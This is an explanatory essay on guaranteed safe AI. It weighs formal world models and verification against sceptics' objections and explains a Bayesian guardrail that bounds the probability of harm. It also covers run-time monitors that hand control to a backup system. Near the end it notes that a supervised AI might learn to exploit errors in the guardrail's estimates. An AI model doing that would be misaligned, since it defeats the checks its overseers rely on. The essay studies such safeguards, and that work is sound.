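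Hidden state is a larger problem when the specification is about harm to people. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares two theories of the same data. In one, a signal means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that a device has recorded harm. As long as the device works, both theories predict the same observations, so the data cannot favour either. An engineer can check a robot's faulty sensor against a better instrument, but no such instrument exists for many kinds of harm.

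Larger learned world models also lack a bound on their error relative to the real system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not derive one. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which agents learn world models with "measurable abstraction error", but measuring the error does not establish a bound on it. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which cites 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

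### The sceptics' case

Dickson (2024) gives the fullest written criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that models of the physical world are rough approximations of it. In the Perseverance mission to Mars, engineers formally verified that the lander's software was free of certain bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40 per cent.

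Dickson expects the threats that matter most to be too complex to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, but predicting a new virus's effects in detail would require simulating a human body over years. Nobody could supply the data needed to start such a simulation either. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain.

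Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a shorter version of the argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model moves the safety problem rather than solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

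Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs its model to be accurate only for the plan it chooses, while a verifier's model has to be accurate for every plan it might approve.

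### Loose models and narrow applications

Ammann replies to the sceptics that a world model can be sound without being exact. A model that gives only an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature is imprecise, but if the bound is true, it can support a safety proof.

For viruses, Ammann suggests modelling only how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. If no viral protein can help the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect people. Loose models usually reject some acceptable cases, and this one would reject some useful gene therapies. The method takes much less computation than simulating a body, but its soundness depends on the biological claim that these interactions are the only way in. It also doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as Dickson's example of somebody using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert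 a sequence into human cells.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, describes an approach that doesn't require modelling the biology. A biosafety board would make the hard judgement about which sequences are safe, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make any sequence the board hasn't approved. The world model then has to describe only the machine, which engineers can design to be easy to verify.

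Ammann also limits the claim to domains with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots. In another comment, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates describe narrow domains when they discuss feasibility but general AI when they discuss importance. Hatfield-Dodds also calls the idea that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration.

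Results on small systems partly answer whether a sound model can be tight enough to use. The conformant models of robot arms had usable reachable sets, while the matrix-zonotope sets for a five-state linear system soon became too large to be useful. For a grid or a supply chain, this is still an open empirical question.

### Physics that people can audit

Proponents prefer models that people can read to fitted networks. In the comments on Dickson's essay, Omohundro argues that the fundamental laws of physics are complete for everyday purposes, and that each engineering discipline has formal models with design rules grounded in those laws. Other commenters disagree about how firm that grounding is. One replies that engineers choose their approximations case by case, rely on measurements at the higher level, and overbuild to suppress effects their models omit. On this view, nobody could predict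 the unusual forms of ice from quantum theory without having seen water freeze. Another answers that each simplification loses accuracy in a known way.

The two sides disagree about whether a trustworthy error bound ε exists between the basic equations and the working model, a question control engineers face in every project. The Munich group's work on a six-joint arm suggests caution, because an expert can audit what a model contains more easily than what it leaves out. The equations all had a clear physical meaning, yet four of the six models omitted a short delay and led to unstable controllers.

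Dickson's last objection is that a proof may be about a different machine from the one the user has. Ammann suggests tamper-evident hardware and cryptographic authentication, which can tie a proof certificate to a particular design. Neither removes differences between individual machines. For example, a contact model built mostly from one robot's recordings was slightly inaccurate for a second robot.

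### Guarantees from many theories at once

Bengio and colleagues replace the single world model with a distribution over theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and observations raise or lower it by Bayes' rule. Before allowing an action, a guardrail calculates the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible and uses the highest.

To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of all theories ranked at or above it. For example:

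| Theory | Current probability | Probability of harm | Kept with α = 0.05? | Kept with α = 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.01 | 0.60 | No | Yes |

The bound on harm is 2 per cent with the larger α and 60 per cent with the smaller one. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every moment. The highest harm estimate from any theory in the set is then a valid upper bound on harm, even when the data are not independent draws from one distribution.

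The experiment used a simulated game with ten possible actions and 25 turns. An action's average reward depended on a hidden list of ten binary values, with all 1,024 possible lists equally likely at the start. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game. For δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simple average over all the theories.

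Set-membership methods also keep every model that the data allow, and both approaches' guarantees depend on the collection containing the truth. The game was set up so that one of the 1,024 theories was true. If no theory in the collection is true, the theorem gives no bound. With independent data, the probabilities then concentrate on the theories that are closest to the truth on average, but closeness on average does not limit the worst-case error.

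The method could need far less data than covering a space with samples. Suppose specifying the true theory takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For δ = 0.05, about 1,004 bits of evidence are then enough to eliminate a false theory with the same prior. The data required therefore grows in proportion to the theory's complexity, rather than exponentially with the number of dimensions.

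The data can only distinguish theories that make different predictions about the recorded situations. A false theory that differs from the truth only in unrecorded situations never becomes less probable relative to it. Such a theory may predict disaster for every new action, in which case the guardrail forbids them all. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem. Another is that exact Bayesian inference is usually intractable. A neural network would have to approximate it, and the AI under supervision might learn to exploit errors in the network's estimates.

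### Monitoring as part of the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking at run time for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and switching to a trusted backup system if they appear. Ammann adds that with the black-box Simplex architecture, the verifier can work over short horizons and only has to show that the backup can still recover the system. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation is good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann notes that it has no certified error bound, and suggests that a monitor could detect a mismatch and hand over to a backup.

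In control, the guarantee holds only if the residuals stay within a limit, and a run-time monitor checks whether they do. Hatfield-Dodds considers run-time monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be right if the guarantee were unconditional.

Whether a backup controller can restore safety depends on the application. A grid operator may be able to fall back on conservative manual settings. But no backup can undo an AI's release of a dangerous pathogen or leak of a secret, so in those cases the model has to be right the first time.

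### What better AI can contribute

Both sides expect AI to help with proofs, but they disagree about how much it will help with modelling and specification. Dickson argued in 2024 that these were the harder steps, and that AI would not help much with them until it was too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write formal models, point out gaps and generate counterexamples, while people audit the result.

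AI progress since then has been faster than Dalrymple planned for, and its clearest effect has been to strengthen the verifier. A better verifier does not reduce the model error. For AI-written software, Krentsel and colleagues expect the bottlenecks to become realistic testing, which is often costly, and human judgement about requirements. For a physical plant, realistic testing means more runs on the plant, and AI can't shorten those runs.
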